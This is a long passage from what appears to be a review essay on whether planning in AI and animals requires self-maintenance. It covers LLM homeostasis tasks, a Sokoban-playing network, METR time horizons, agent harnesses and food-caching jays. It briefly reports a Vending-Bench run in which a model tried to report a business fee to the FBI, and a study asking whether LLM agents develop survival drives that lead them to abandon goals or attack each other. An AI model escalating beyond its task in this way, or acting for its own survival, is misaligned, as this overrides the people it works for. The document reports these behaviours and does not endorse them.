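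Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models could keep a variable in balance over a long series of decisions. At each step, the variable changed at random by between −5 and +3, and the model could add any whole number of units, including zero. It received a small reward for each unit it added and a large penalty if the variable strayed more than 10 units from its target. Since the random changes lowered the variable by one unit per step on average, the model could succeed by adding to it only when it was low. A harder version had two such variables.

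The experimenters ran each task ten times for 100 steps with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models from 2024 that their developers have since replaced. In many runs the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then began to fail. Some kept adding to a variable long after it had passed its target, at times in ever larger amounts, and others maintained one variable but neglected the other. The models' context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once, were still far from full. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models had begun to imitate their own earlier actions instead of responding to the results.

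These tasks test task continuity more than self-maintenance. The variable was a number in a text, and the run continued for 100 steps no matter how badly the model regulated it. The tasks also required little planning, because the model could work out a good action from the current reading alone. The models also fell into repetitive patterns on tasks with no homeostatic variable, such as harvesting a resource that grows back. This suggests that the problem came from repeating similar decisions many times, but the tasks were not equally difficult, so comparing them cannot show whether homeostasis made the problem better or worse.

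### Language models in simulated worlds

Sugarscape is a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents roam a grid, gather sugar and die when they run out. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a similar world in which language models control the agents. The agents move among sources of energy, and the experimenters do not explicitly tell them to survive. The experiment is meant to show whether survival behaviour appears anyway, and whether it could lead agents to abandon other goals, compete for resources or attack one another.

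Leaving out the instruction rules out simple obedience as an explanation, but the agent could still be imitating the many human stories in which hungry people look for food and fight over it. To rule out imitation too, an experimenter could compare worlds where energy helps the agent reach an assigned goal with worlds where it doesn't.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) describes language-model agents that act in an open world instead of a closed simulation. Social structure emerged among the agents, and they earned their first outside income. Masumori does not claim to have created artificial life. If agents came to depend on such income to pay for their computing, they would have to do useful work to keep running, and a survival need would for once coincide with an external goal.

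The language models in these experiments had all acquired their abilities in training before researchers gave them an energy level to maintain. The experiments therefore cannot show that a system must have such a need before it can become an agent, though they can show how an existing system behaves when it acquires one, and perhaps whether the need makes it more reliable.

### Survival needs and external goals

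The position paper *AGI Needs Hunger* argues that artificial general intelligence will need "artificial hunger", an internal pressure to obtain energy, to have real agency and direct its own learning. An experiment could support this as a claim about how agency develops if it compared learners that have a survival need with learners that have an equally difficult external goal, and found that only the first group came to plan. The existing studies did not make this comparison.

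| Study | What differed between conditions | What the experimenters measured | Equally difficult external goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egbert and colleagues | Foods, blocking chemicals and poisons | Where the bacteria gathered | No |
| Egbert | What the cell responded to | Survival | No |
| Woolford and Egbert | Early and late stages of learning | Shapes caught or avoided | No |
| Hamon and colleagues | Ways of searching for patterns | Survival and speed | No |
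| Yoshida and Man | Access to the partner's state and a share in its needs | Length of runs, food passed | No |
| Berseth and colleagues | Reward for low surprise, novelty or success in the game | Deaths, rows cleared, damage | Yes, but low surprise is not a survival need |
| Man and colleagues | How the learning rate changed | Accuracy of classification | No |
| Li | Feedback about energy, type of disturbance | Steps survived | No |
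| Pihlakas and Kuriakose | Tasks with and without homeostasis | Balance over 100 steps | No, the tasks differed in difficulty |

These results do not support the developmental reading, because none of the studies measured whether planning developed in one group but not in another. They do not refute it either. A defender can say that the simulated bodies were too simple, the worlds too small or the stakes too artificial, and Christov-Moore and colleagues have described a more demanding kind of agent that might do better. But until somebody builds and tests such an agent, the claim that planning requires a survival need is supported only by argument.

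The evidence supports the facilitation reading somewhat better. Several studies found that a system did better when it could respond to its own internal state. Egbert's best cell responded to its store as well as to the food outside, Li's model lasted longer when it received reports on its energy, and the network of Man and colleagues coped with a changing world by testing versions of itself. In each case, however, the right action depended on the internal state, so information about that state was bound to be useful. A delivery robot benefits from a battery gauge in the same way, even if an empty battery means only that someone has to recharge it.

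In *The Pro-Action Operator*, Gerpe connected language models to six linked regulators, which work somewhat like thermostats, and described the regulators' state in each model's prompt without telling the model what to do. The models then played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Across 920 combinations of conditions, with models from three providers, the regulated models cooperated more or less depending on the type of opponent. Gerpe takes this to show that such regulation is feasible. Gerpe leaves it to studies with matched controls to determine whether the regulation is necessary, whether it improves the players' scores, and whether the wording of the prompt alone explains the effect.

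## Long-horizon planning in AI systems that do not maintain themselves

A counterexample to the developmental reading must be a system that plans, not one that only repeats a learned routine. In 2025, two research groups looked for plans inside trained networks, then altered those plans to see whether the behaviour would change to match.

### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level may become unsolvable. Pushing each box to the nearest target without considering the others will often block their way.

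Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that learned this game by trial and error. Nobody gave it a model of the game, a procedure for searching through moves, or any human games to copy. It gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The network's design, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets it carry information from one step to the next and do several rounds of computation before each move.

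Bush and colleagues reasoned that a planner would have to represent what will happen on each square. They looked inside the network for the direction from which the player would next step onto a square, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a fact from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. The probes predicted the network's later moves much better than similar probes given only the board.

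The researchers used these probes to track the network's plan as it formed over successive rounds of computation. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they joined. In some levels the network first planned a short route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one that did.

A probe can also find information that a network never uses, just as the agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem may never use their world models to plan. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, and added to the network's activity the pattern that the probes associated with the long route. The network then usually took the long route, so the plan they had found guided its moves.

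The network also benefited from extra time to compute, whereas a fixed routine would not. When the experimenters made the network stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, the plan that the probes decoded became more accurate, and the network solved more levels.

This network regulates no body, has no energy store to deplete and cannot die. When it makes a level unsolvable, it moves on to another. The small penalty for each step only makes quick solutions worth more than slow ones, so it is a poor analogue of hunger. The network learned to plan because planning raised its score. The general form of the developmental reading is therefore false. A defender can still object that a warehouse of a few dozen squares is a small, closed environment, and that planning in an open one requires something more.

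### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models work in a much broader domain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. A language model produces text one token at a time, so it could write the second line and choose a rhyme only at the end. If it did, nothing in its activity at the start of the line should correspond to the last word.

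The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that tend to correspond to particular concepts. They gave the model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended sensibly in "green" but did not rhyme. The middle of the line changed along with its end, which suggests that the model had been choosing earlier words to suit the last one.

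This plan covers fewer than a dozen words, and Lindsey and colleagues found that their methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the model had learned to plan this way without a body or needs. The experiment does not show how far ahead newer and stronger models plan when they work on a task for hours.

### How long a task current systems can complete

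The usual yardstick for this is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time. The curve has roughly the form

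p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of 2.5 hours and a 20 percent chance of completing one of 40 hours.

The horizon has lengthened quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's first reasoning model reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026, assesses models on work relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026), in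 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

A horizon of a week refers to the time a person would need for a task. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person could do in a week. METR compares its figures to the work of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and notes that someone who knows the project would often be faster. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem and one has to remember what one has already tried. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them in parallel.

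The longest estimates are also the least certain. METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if its suite includes tasks the model fails. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added tasks that should take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

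Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had itself acknowledged between its original tasks and real work. Few of those tasks required an agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and few heavily punished a single mistake. A living thing has to cope with scarcity and fatal errors to maintain itself, so a planner that was good at METR's tasks might still cope badly with both.

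Agents do less well on the work that AI companies give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed on their own 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

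In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that the benchmark is badly misleading. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas METR's chart showed 4 hours at the same reliability for a model from early 2026. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark times people who are new to a problem. Naam allows up to a factor of ten for this and still finds a large difference. The real-work figures do not refute the counterexample, however, because a system that completes nearly half of a set of two-to-four-hour research tasks can carry out long tasks, though not reliably.

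These models' time horizons grew several thousandfold on METR's scale, from 30 seconds to a week, without any developer giving them a body to regulate. Some experimenters have given language models an energy budget, but only after the models had acquired their abilities. The time horizon alone doesn't show how an agent succeeds, and an agent may sometimes rely on knowledge or fast coding instead of foresight. But it is hard to see how an agent could debug a large system for the equivalent of several days without choosing at least some steps for what they would later make possible.

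### Tasks that need judgment

Models also did poorly on two of the new tasks in the November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees did not consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A defender of self-maintenance might have predicted this weakness. Jaeger holds that algorithms cannot judge what is relevant because they have no goals of their own. Both tasks depend on such judgment, and a file of instructions cannot easily supply it.

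Another explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a score, and a computer can check whether code runs or a proof is valid much more easily than whether a research question is worth asking. Models would then be weak wherever success is hard to check, whether or not they had anything at stake. Recent improvement fits this explanation better. METR's graders had rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America. The models improved without maintaining themselves, though this evidence covers only one kind of task and relies on the opinions of a few graders. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will stay hard to establish.

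Jaeger's explanation would be more convincing if AI systems stopped improving at judgment while they kept improving at tasks with checkable answers, and if systems with needs of their own then showed better judgment. Nobody has tested the second condition yet.

### Is the planning borrowed from living people?

A defender of the self-maintenance requirement may accept that language models plan but argue that they learned to do so from beings that maintain themselves. Their training text contains recipes, travel itineraries, repair manuals and accounts of how people got out of trouble. Living people worked out these plans, often because something mattered to them, and a language model may just be recombining the results.

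The Sokoban network is a good answer to the objection that designers supply the planning, because it learned from the game alone. Older game-playing systems also planned ahead without maintaining themselves, though their designers gave them more help. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and beat the strongest programs of the time. But its designers had written a procedure for searching through future moves and gave it the rules to search with, so one could say that they had supplied the planning. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, learned its own model of how each game would develop and searched through that instead, though programmers had still written the search.

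Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) also removed the search from Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they report that the program's network, choosing moves without search, internally represented a good move two turns ahead and used this to choose its present move. Together with the Sokoban result, this shows that networks can learn to look ahead without human examples or a hand-written search.

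A defender of the precondition can still make the more limited claim that, in practice, open-ended planning may need either self-maintenance or a large record left by beings that maintain themselves. The game-playing systems all had a simulator in which they could play millions of games and start again after every loss, and each game had a clear winner or score. The planners that handle open-ended work were all first trained on human text.

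Dreamer, an algorithm that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to mine diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Mining diamonds requires a long chain of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe, in worlds that differ from one game to the next. Dreamer trains on sequences predicted by its learned world model. This is only a partial test of whether such planning requires self-maintenance, because Dreamer's character can die, and a defender of that requirement could attribute some of the foresight to that danger. A version with an invulnerable character and equally difficult goals would be a cleaner test.

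The borrowed-planning reply also confuses the source of a skill with its use. Someone who learned chess from books still plans in a position that no book contains. Likewise, a language model still plans when it debugs a program written after the model's training ended.

### Is the maintenance borrowed as well?

A defender of the self-maintenance precondition can also argue that an LLM agent is a planner that does receive maintenance, from the people who keep its machines running.

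An AI system that relies on others for its upkeep is less independent, but its ability to plan does not depend on who does the repairs. Suppose the same model runs on two computers, one maintained by technicians and the other charging itself from solar panels and ordering its own spare parts. Given the same input and the same random choices, the model will produce the same plan on both. The self-sufficient computer will keep running longer if the technicians leave, and that independence may matter a great deal.

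The case would be different if repair work taught a system something it could not learn otherwise. For example, an agent that had to manage its own power and spare parts might become better at managing scarce resources in general. Testing this facilitation reading would require comparing that agent with one that had managed someone else's power and spare parts.

Independence matters more when engineers want an agent to run without a fixed end. *Artificial Id* (2026) contrasts an ordinary run, which ends with its task, with a persistent agent that carries its state and drives from one task to the next. Under this proposal, the harness would maintain the conditions the agent needs to keep adapting, including trustworthy observations, stored state, and limits on what the agent may do, rather than specify each change in behaviour. Even then, the software around the model does much of the maintenance,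 on terms its designers set.

### When errors breed errors

Long tasks do seem to require a thinner kind of self-regulation, the task continuity that keeps an agent's goals and working memory in order. If every step succeeds with probability p and the agent cannot repair mistakes, its chance of completing H steps is p^H. The number of steps it can complete with a chance of success s is therefore

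H = ln s / ln p

A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which might look negligible on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), who make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also tested whether accuracy stays constant from step to step. They gave language models a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn the model received some of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The model needed no plan of its own and no outside knowledge, so any failure had to be in carrying out the steps. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even where both were almost perfect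 on a single turn. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

Part of the decline came from the length of the text. To isolate the rest, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes, then measured accuracy at a later turn. Models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. This may be because a text predictor given a document full of errors tends to continue it with more errors. Pihlakas and Kuriakose had suspected something similar in their balancing tasks. Making the models larger did not remove the effect, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

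These results support the view that a long task requires some regulation of the agent's working state, but they don't show that the agent must do the regulating. When the experimenters removed errors from the record, the model did better without having corrected anything itself. Training the model differently also fixed the problem, and this training involved no threat to the model's existence.

### A vending machine business

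*Vending-Bench*, by Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, tests whether a model can keep a simple business going. The model starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. If it can't pay the fee for ten days in a row, the simulation ends. Each decision is easy, but the model must make a great many, and the consequences of an order may arrive days later.

In the original experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, but every model had some runs that failed badly. A model might forget an order, or send someone to restock the machine before the goods had arrived, and never recover. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, found that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these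 breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up, so a lack of memory alone doesn't explain them.

The business could go bankrupt, which gave the model something like precariousness at the level of the task, but this did not prevent the breakdowns. The sequel, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in February 2026. Both kept the business profitable for the year, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000.

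A test of this kind measures persistence, which the time horizon leaves out. *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes the persistence of a piece of work from its difficulty and from how long it takes to carry out. An agent that watches over a shop for a year remains responsible for whatever happens during that year, even if each response takes a minute. It must stay ready to respond, and continuous upkeep of memory and commitments matters most in this kind of work.

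### Whether coherence belongs to the model or the harness

The software around the model does much of this upkeep. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish three things that people often confuse. A task has a long horizon if it needs many dependent actions, a model has a long context if it can take in a lot of text at once, and a whole system has long-term memory if information stays available from one step or session to another. An agent with a short context can therefore complete a long task if its harness keeps good summaries. Chen and colleagues use "coherence" for actions that stay consistent with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan.

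Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that coherence and error recovery belong to the harness. At each step the harness decides which part of the stored state the model will see. The model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out, checks the result and updates the state. Without the harness, the model retains nothing and has no way to learn that an action failed. Zhang and colleagues call a run stable if

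E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t] ≤ V(s_t)

where s_t is the state at step t and V is its distance from the states that fit the goal. On average, then, the agent must not drift away from the goal. The formula resembles the homeostatic drive of Keramati and Gutkin, but here the distance is from a goal that a user has set, and the user can replace the goal tomorrow.

They propose two further measures. Control lag is the number of steps between when a fault is detected and when a correction reaches the model, which keeps acting on bad information in the meantime. Context drift is how far the context window's content has moved from its starting point. Context drift seems a doubtful measure, because the context ought to change as work progresses. After a day of debugging, the useful information is largely what the agent has found since it began.

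The evidence that harnesses matter is strong. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent with a standard harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code. That gap is larger than the 4.9-point difference among six leading models using the standard harness. On a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with one harness and 34 percent with another. Simplifying a harness can also improve results. When the company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, its success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent.

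These figures don't establish that coherence comes from the harness alone. Zhang and colleagues restrict their thesis to models of comparable ability, and a comparison among similar models will naturally find small differences. When Sinha and colleagues changed only the model, using one trained to reason, the tendency of earlier errors to cause later ones largely disappeared. Chen and colleagues agree that the harness often sets the limit, but they list how to divide credit between model and harness as an open problem.

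For the question of self-maintenance, where the system's boundary is drawn matters more than which part gets credit for completing the task. If "the system" means only the model, the harness keeps its goals and memory in order, and the model completes long tasks without regulating itself even in this thin sense. If the system includes the harness, it does regulate itself, but only by maintaining records and checking results. Engineers' definitions of an agent tend to include the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), for example, lists "state maintenance" among an agent's five operations, along with perception, decision-making, action and adaptation to feedback. This does not settle whether such a system would also count as an agent on the definitional reading. With either boundary, the system can complete long tasks without producing its own parts.

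Some engineers do use the language of self-maintenance. *Synergy* (2026) describes an agent whose agenda wakes it at set times or after certain events, and counts reflecting, organizing its knowledge and planning as "self-maintenance". *Agents in the Large* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary task, such as writing a report, from a "lifecycle task" that maintains a condition on which later tasks depend, such as recording the format that all future reports should follow. Such maintenance probably makes agents more reliable, but it depends on planning of a kind, since a system has to expect future tasks in order to prepare for them. This is closer to the reverse of the order the developmental reading needs, in which self-maintenance comes first.

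Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves unless they have an outside check, such as a test that the code must pass. They also find that feedback given only at the end of a task teaches an agent less as tasks get longer, so researchers increasingly reward individual steps. Engineers can grade the steps of any task, which already gives them frequent feedback. A body with needs would supply frequent feedback too, and this is perhaps the best practical argument for giving a machine one.

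### Closure that lasts only as long as a task

Vieira and Gabora (2026), in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, try to connect current AI with the biological idea of closure. They use a model of chemical networks from research on the origin of life. In these networks, each reaction has a catalyst within the network, and the reactions can build all their ingredients from a basic supply called the food set. Vieira and Gabora apply the model to thought by treating ideas and stimuli as the chemicals, with one idea helping to produce another. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) uses the term "task closure" in a different sense, only for an agent reaching the intended result, such as submitting an order or updating a document.

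They conclude that AI systems have limited closure of this sort within a task but none that persists from one context to the next. They also suggest that such networks may form briefly when a language model learns a new task from examples in its prompt. They are writing about consciousness, which they think requires persistent closure, and they present the work as an initial phase.

If they are right about current systems, LLM agents complete tasks that would take a human days without persistent closure, so persistent closure is not a precondition for tasks of that length. A defender could reply that planning requires only temporary closure, lasting as long as the task. Researchers could test this claim, and the Sokoban network would be a good place to start because they can already read its plans and could look for closure while a plan forms. They would need a criterion for closure strict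 enough to exclude trivial loops.

The missing persistence may also be a matter of engineering. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of persistence, including memory of past events, stored skills and continuing permission to act, and notes that a system can have one without the others. Voyager, a language-model agent from 2023, explored Minecraft and saved each skill it learned in a library as a small program. It could then combine these programs with the game's basic commands to build more complex skills across many tasks, which is at least close to the pattern that Vieira and Gabora describe. But the library stays intact on a disk when nobody runs the agent, so even if it counts as persistent closure, it lacks the precariousness of a cell.

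## What evolution shows about the order of self-maintenance and planning

In the history of life, self-maintenance came before planning. Crows, apes and people all descend from single cells that maintained themselves billions of years before any creature planned for the next day. Every known animal that plans also maintains itself, although some machines plan without doing so. A defender of the developmental reading can argue by analogy that self-maintenance has to come first in machines too, since evolution is the only known process that has produced planners without help from earlier planners.

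### Many planners, one origin

Foresight probably evolved more than once, which seems to strengthen this argument. *Time in mind*, a review of research on how people and animals deal with time, dates the split between the ancestors of crows and those of mammals to about 320 million years ago, and the split between cephalopods and vertebrates to more than 550 million years ago. Crows and apes both show signs of planning, and cuttlefish, which are cephalopods, will pass up food to wait for better prey. If these abilities arose separately, biologists can compare several independent cases to find out what favours foresight.

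However, all these animals inherited self-maintenance from the same early cells, so they count as a single case on the question of what planning requires. Every natural planner also inherited proteins built from left-handed amino acids, but nobody concludes that planning requires them. There are reasons to connect planning with self-maintenance and none to connect it with the handedness of molecules, but those reasons have to show by themselves that planning requires self-maintenance, because the shared ancestry adds nothing to them.

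Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If planning requires self-maintenance, the probability that every natural planner maintains itself is 1. If planning does not require it, the probability is still close to 1, because there was nobody on the early Earth to build, fuel or repair anything, so whatever lasted long enough to evolve a brain had to keep itself going. The fact that natural planners maintain themselves therefore hardly favours either hypothesis. Planners from another planet would add little evidence if they had evolved under the same conditions.

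Self-maintenance was not enough to produce foresight, since bacteria, plants, fungi and sponges have maintained themselves for hundreds of millions of years or more without evolving it, as far as anyone knows. A bacterium can find food by reacting to its present state, so machinery for planning would use energy and bring little benefit. Something else must explain why a few lineages acquired foresight when most did not.

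### Where planning pays

One proposal is that planning became useful to vertebrates once they could see far enough. Even the clearest water dims light so quickly that most of what a fish can see is already within striking range. *A short natural history of mental time travels* explains that fish therefore have extremely fast escape responses. A fish that stopped to weigh its options would often die. Vertebrates began to move onto land around 380 million years ago. Animals can see about a hundred times as far there, so they could have a minute or two to decide instead of about a second.

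*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) tested whether the extra time would make planning worthwhile. In its simulation, a prey animal crosses a grid to reach safety while a predator hunts it. One version of the prey plans before each move by simulating sequences of its own moves and the predator's replies, using the same kind of search as AlphaZero, and picks the move with the best expected result. The other version acts from habit, choosing a complete route that has worked before and following it to the end, whatever the predator does. Mugan and MacIver took these routes from the planner's successes, so that the habitual prey would not do worse merely because it had learned less.

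Planning took a lot of computation even in this small world. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves, so a prey that could simulate 5,000 states could look only about six moves ahead. Safety was at least 14 moves away, and there are about 268 million sequences of that length.

In open water, longer sight helped the prey to survive, but habit did as well as planning at every visual range. Roughly the same tactic, keeping to the edge, always worked. On land, the result depended on how cluttered the landscape was. Mugan and MacIver generated 200 landscapes, from completely open (0 on their scale) to densely obstructed (0.9). Planning beat habit only between 0.4 and 0.6, where open patches alternate with cover, as in savanna. There the prey could hide behind an obstacle or lure the predator round it, and the right choice depended on what the predator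 did. In the most varied landscapes, planning prey that could see only five cells or fewer did no better than habitual prey with long sight.

A version of the prey that relied on habit in poorly connected areas, and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones, survived about as often as one that planned at every step.

These simulations show where planning would help an animal, but they don't show that planning evolved there. The prey started with a complete map and an accurate model of the predator, so it didn't have to learn either. Mugan and MacIver also point out that many reptiles live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence that they plan. Brain size and the slower nerve tissue of cold-blooded animals may have limited their planning, since the computing time required grows exponentially with the number of steps planned. They think planning probably first evolved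 for more stable problems than a chase, such as working out a route past a predator's den by smell.

Every simulated prey in the experiment died if the predator caught it, in open water as well as in savanna, but this threat made planning useful only where the prey could see far and the ground was broken. Planning would have been useful in the same places if the predator had merely sent the prey back to the start.

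The psychologist Michael Tomasello proposed a longer sequence in a 2022 book on the evolution of agency. He does not count very simple animals such as nematode worms as agents, because they respond to stimuli without pursuing goals flexibly. The first agents in his sequence are early vertebrates, modelled on living lizards, which could pursue goals and hold back an action. Early mammals, modelled on squirrels, could also imagine and compare possible actions before acting, which is planning in the sense used here. Great apes could also monitor their own decisions and understand causes, and humans could form joint goals and hold one another to shared norms. Tomasello argues that less predictable surroundings favoured the new form of control at each stage, and that the unpredictability often came from other members of the same species.

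Self-maintenance is present at every stage of this sequence but does not explain the steps between them. A lizard keeps itself alive as completely as an ape does, but the two differ in how they control their decisions. The sequence also covers only the line that led to humans. Crows and cuttlefish are not on that line, so they must have evolved planning by a different route.

### Acting for a need one does not feel

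The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that animals other than humans can act only for needs they feel at the moment, so a thirsty animal can look for water but one that has just drunk cannot provide for tomorrow's thirst. If so, an animal's needs would limit its planning, though one might expect them to help it look ahead if planning grew out of bodily regulation. Suddendorf and Corballis discuss the hypothesis in *The evolution of foresight* as part of the wider question of whether only humans can travel mentally into the future.

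A young squirrel buries nuts before it has lived through a winter, so it can hoard without foreseeing one. Hoarding therefore does not refute the hypothesis. A proper test has to create a future need that instinct could not have prepared the animal for.

Raby and colleagues tried this in 2007 with eight California scrub-jays, birds of the crow family that hide food and recover it later. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. On each of six mornings, each jay was in one of two compartments. One always had food during the first two hours, and the other never did. The food was powdered, so the birds could eat it but not store it. On the sixth evening they received whole food items for the first time and could hide them in either compartment. According to *Time in mind*, they hid an average of 16.3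 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, although they were not hungry at the time.

In a second experiment, the jays were given peanuts in one compartment and kibble in the other each morning, and they stored more of each food in the compartment where it had been missing. Milius's *Bird Plans* quotes Suddendorf, a critic of earlier studies, as calling this the first test of animal planning "to make a strong case". Suddendorf added that it did not show that jays imagine the future as people do, and Nicola Clayton, one of the experimenters, agreed.

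Correia and colleagues, also in 2007, tested jays whose present and future appetites conflicted. A bird that has just eaten its fill of one food loses interest in that food but not in others. The experimenters fed jays one food before they stored and, in one group, a different food before they returned to their stores. Jays in that group were tired of the first food when they stored but would want it when they returned. Over repeated trials, they shifted their storing toward that food. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis objected that the birds had not actually preferred the food that would become more desirable. Cheke and Clayton (2011) answered such criticism in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*. They found that this related species stored appropriately for two different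 future needs despite a conflicting present one.

Both 2007 results have explanations that don't involve planning. In Correia's experiment, the jays stored and recovered food several times, so a jay that found a welcome item might have remembered storing it there and repeated the choice. Raby's jays had only one chance to store food, so they can't have learned this way. But they might tend to spread each food evenly by storing it where they have found less of it, which would also protect their stores from thieves.

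Amodio and colleagues designed a timetable to distinguish planning from a tendency to spread each food evenly across sites. For nine days, Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation while the food alternated daily between two kinds. A bird that entered one compartment on days 1, 4 and 7 might find peanuts, then macadamia nuts, then peanuts. A bird that spreads food evenly should store macadamias there, because it has seen more peanuts in that compartment. But a planner should store peanuts, because the pattern implies that the compartment will have only macadamias on day 10.

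The statistical model that best fitted the jays' behaviour, with a probability of 0.997, was one in which each bird had a favourite food and ignored the differences between compartments. Planning had a probability of 0.0014 and even spreading 0.00001. A simpler second experiment, in which a compartment held either food or none, supported neither planning nor even spreading. These results are weak evidence against planning. Only six birds took part in the first test, and one of them stored nothing and another a single nut. The task was also difficult, since many people would have trouble working out how a two-day cycle and a three-day cycle combine.

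*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) describes a simulated jay that cannot plan. It has a separate hunger for each food, a memory of what it hid where and how long ago, and a rule for learning from success and failure. Whenever it is hungry near a possible hiding place, its tendency to store food there grows slightly. It therefore stocks the compartment where it gets no breakfast because it has been hungry there, not because it expects to be hungry there again. This model matched the results of 28 experiments at least as well as a rival model that replayed past events to predict future ones. Real jays may still plan, since the replay model also did well, but hunger and ordinary learning are enough to make the simulated jay store food where it will need it the next morning.

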